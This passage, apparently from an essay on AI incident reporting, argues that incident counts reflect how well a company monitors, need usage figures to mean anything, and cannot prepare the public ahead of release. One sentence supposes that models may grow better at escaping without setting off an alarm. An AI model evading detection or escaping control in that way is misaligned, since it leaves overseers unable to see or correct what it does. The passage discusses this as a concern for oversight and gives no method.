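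But a company can report only the incidents it notices, so one with poor monitoring could report fewer than a careful one. This problem grows if models are getting better at escaping without setting off an alarm. A count of incidents also means little unless readers know how much the model was used, since three incidents in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than three in a billion.

Evaluators and incident reports can't give the public practice in using a model. Teachers can read that a new system writes undetectable essays, but they won't know how their pupils will use it until the pupils have it. Governments and makers of critical software can act on a report before release, as some did with Mythos. Everyone else will have to do most of their adjusting after the model is released.
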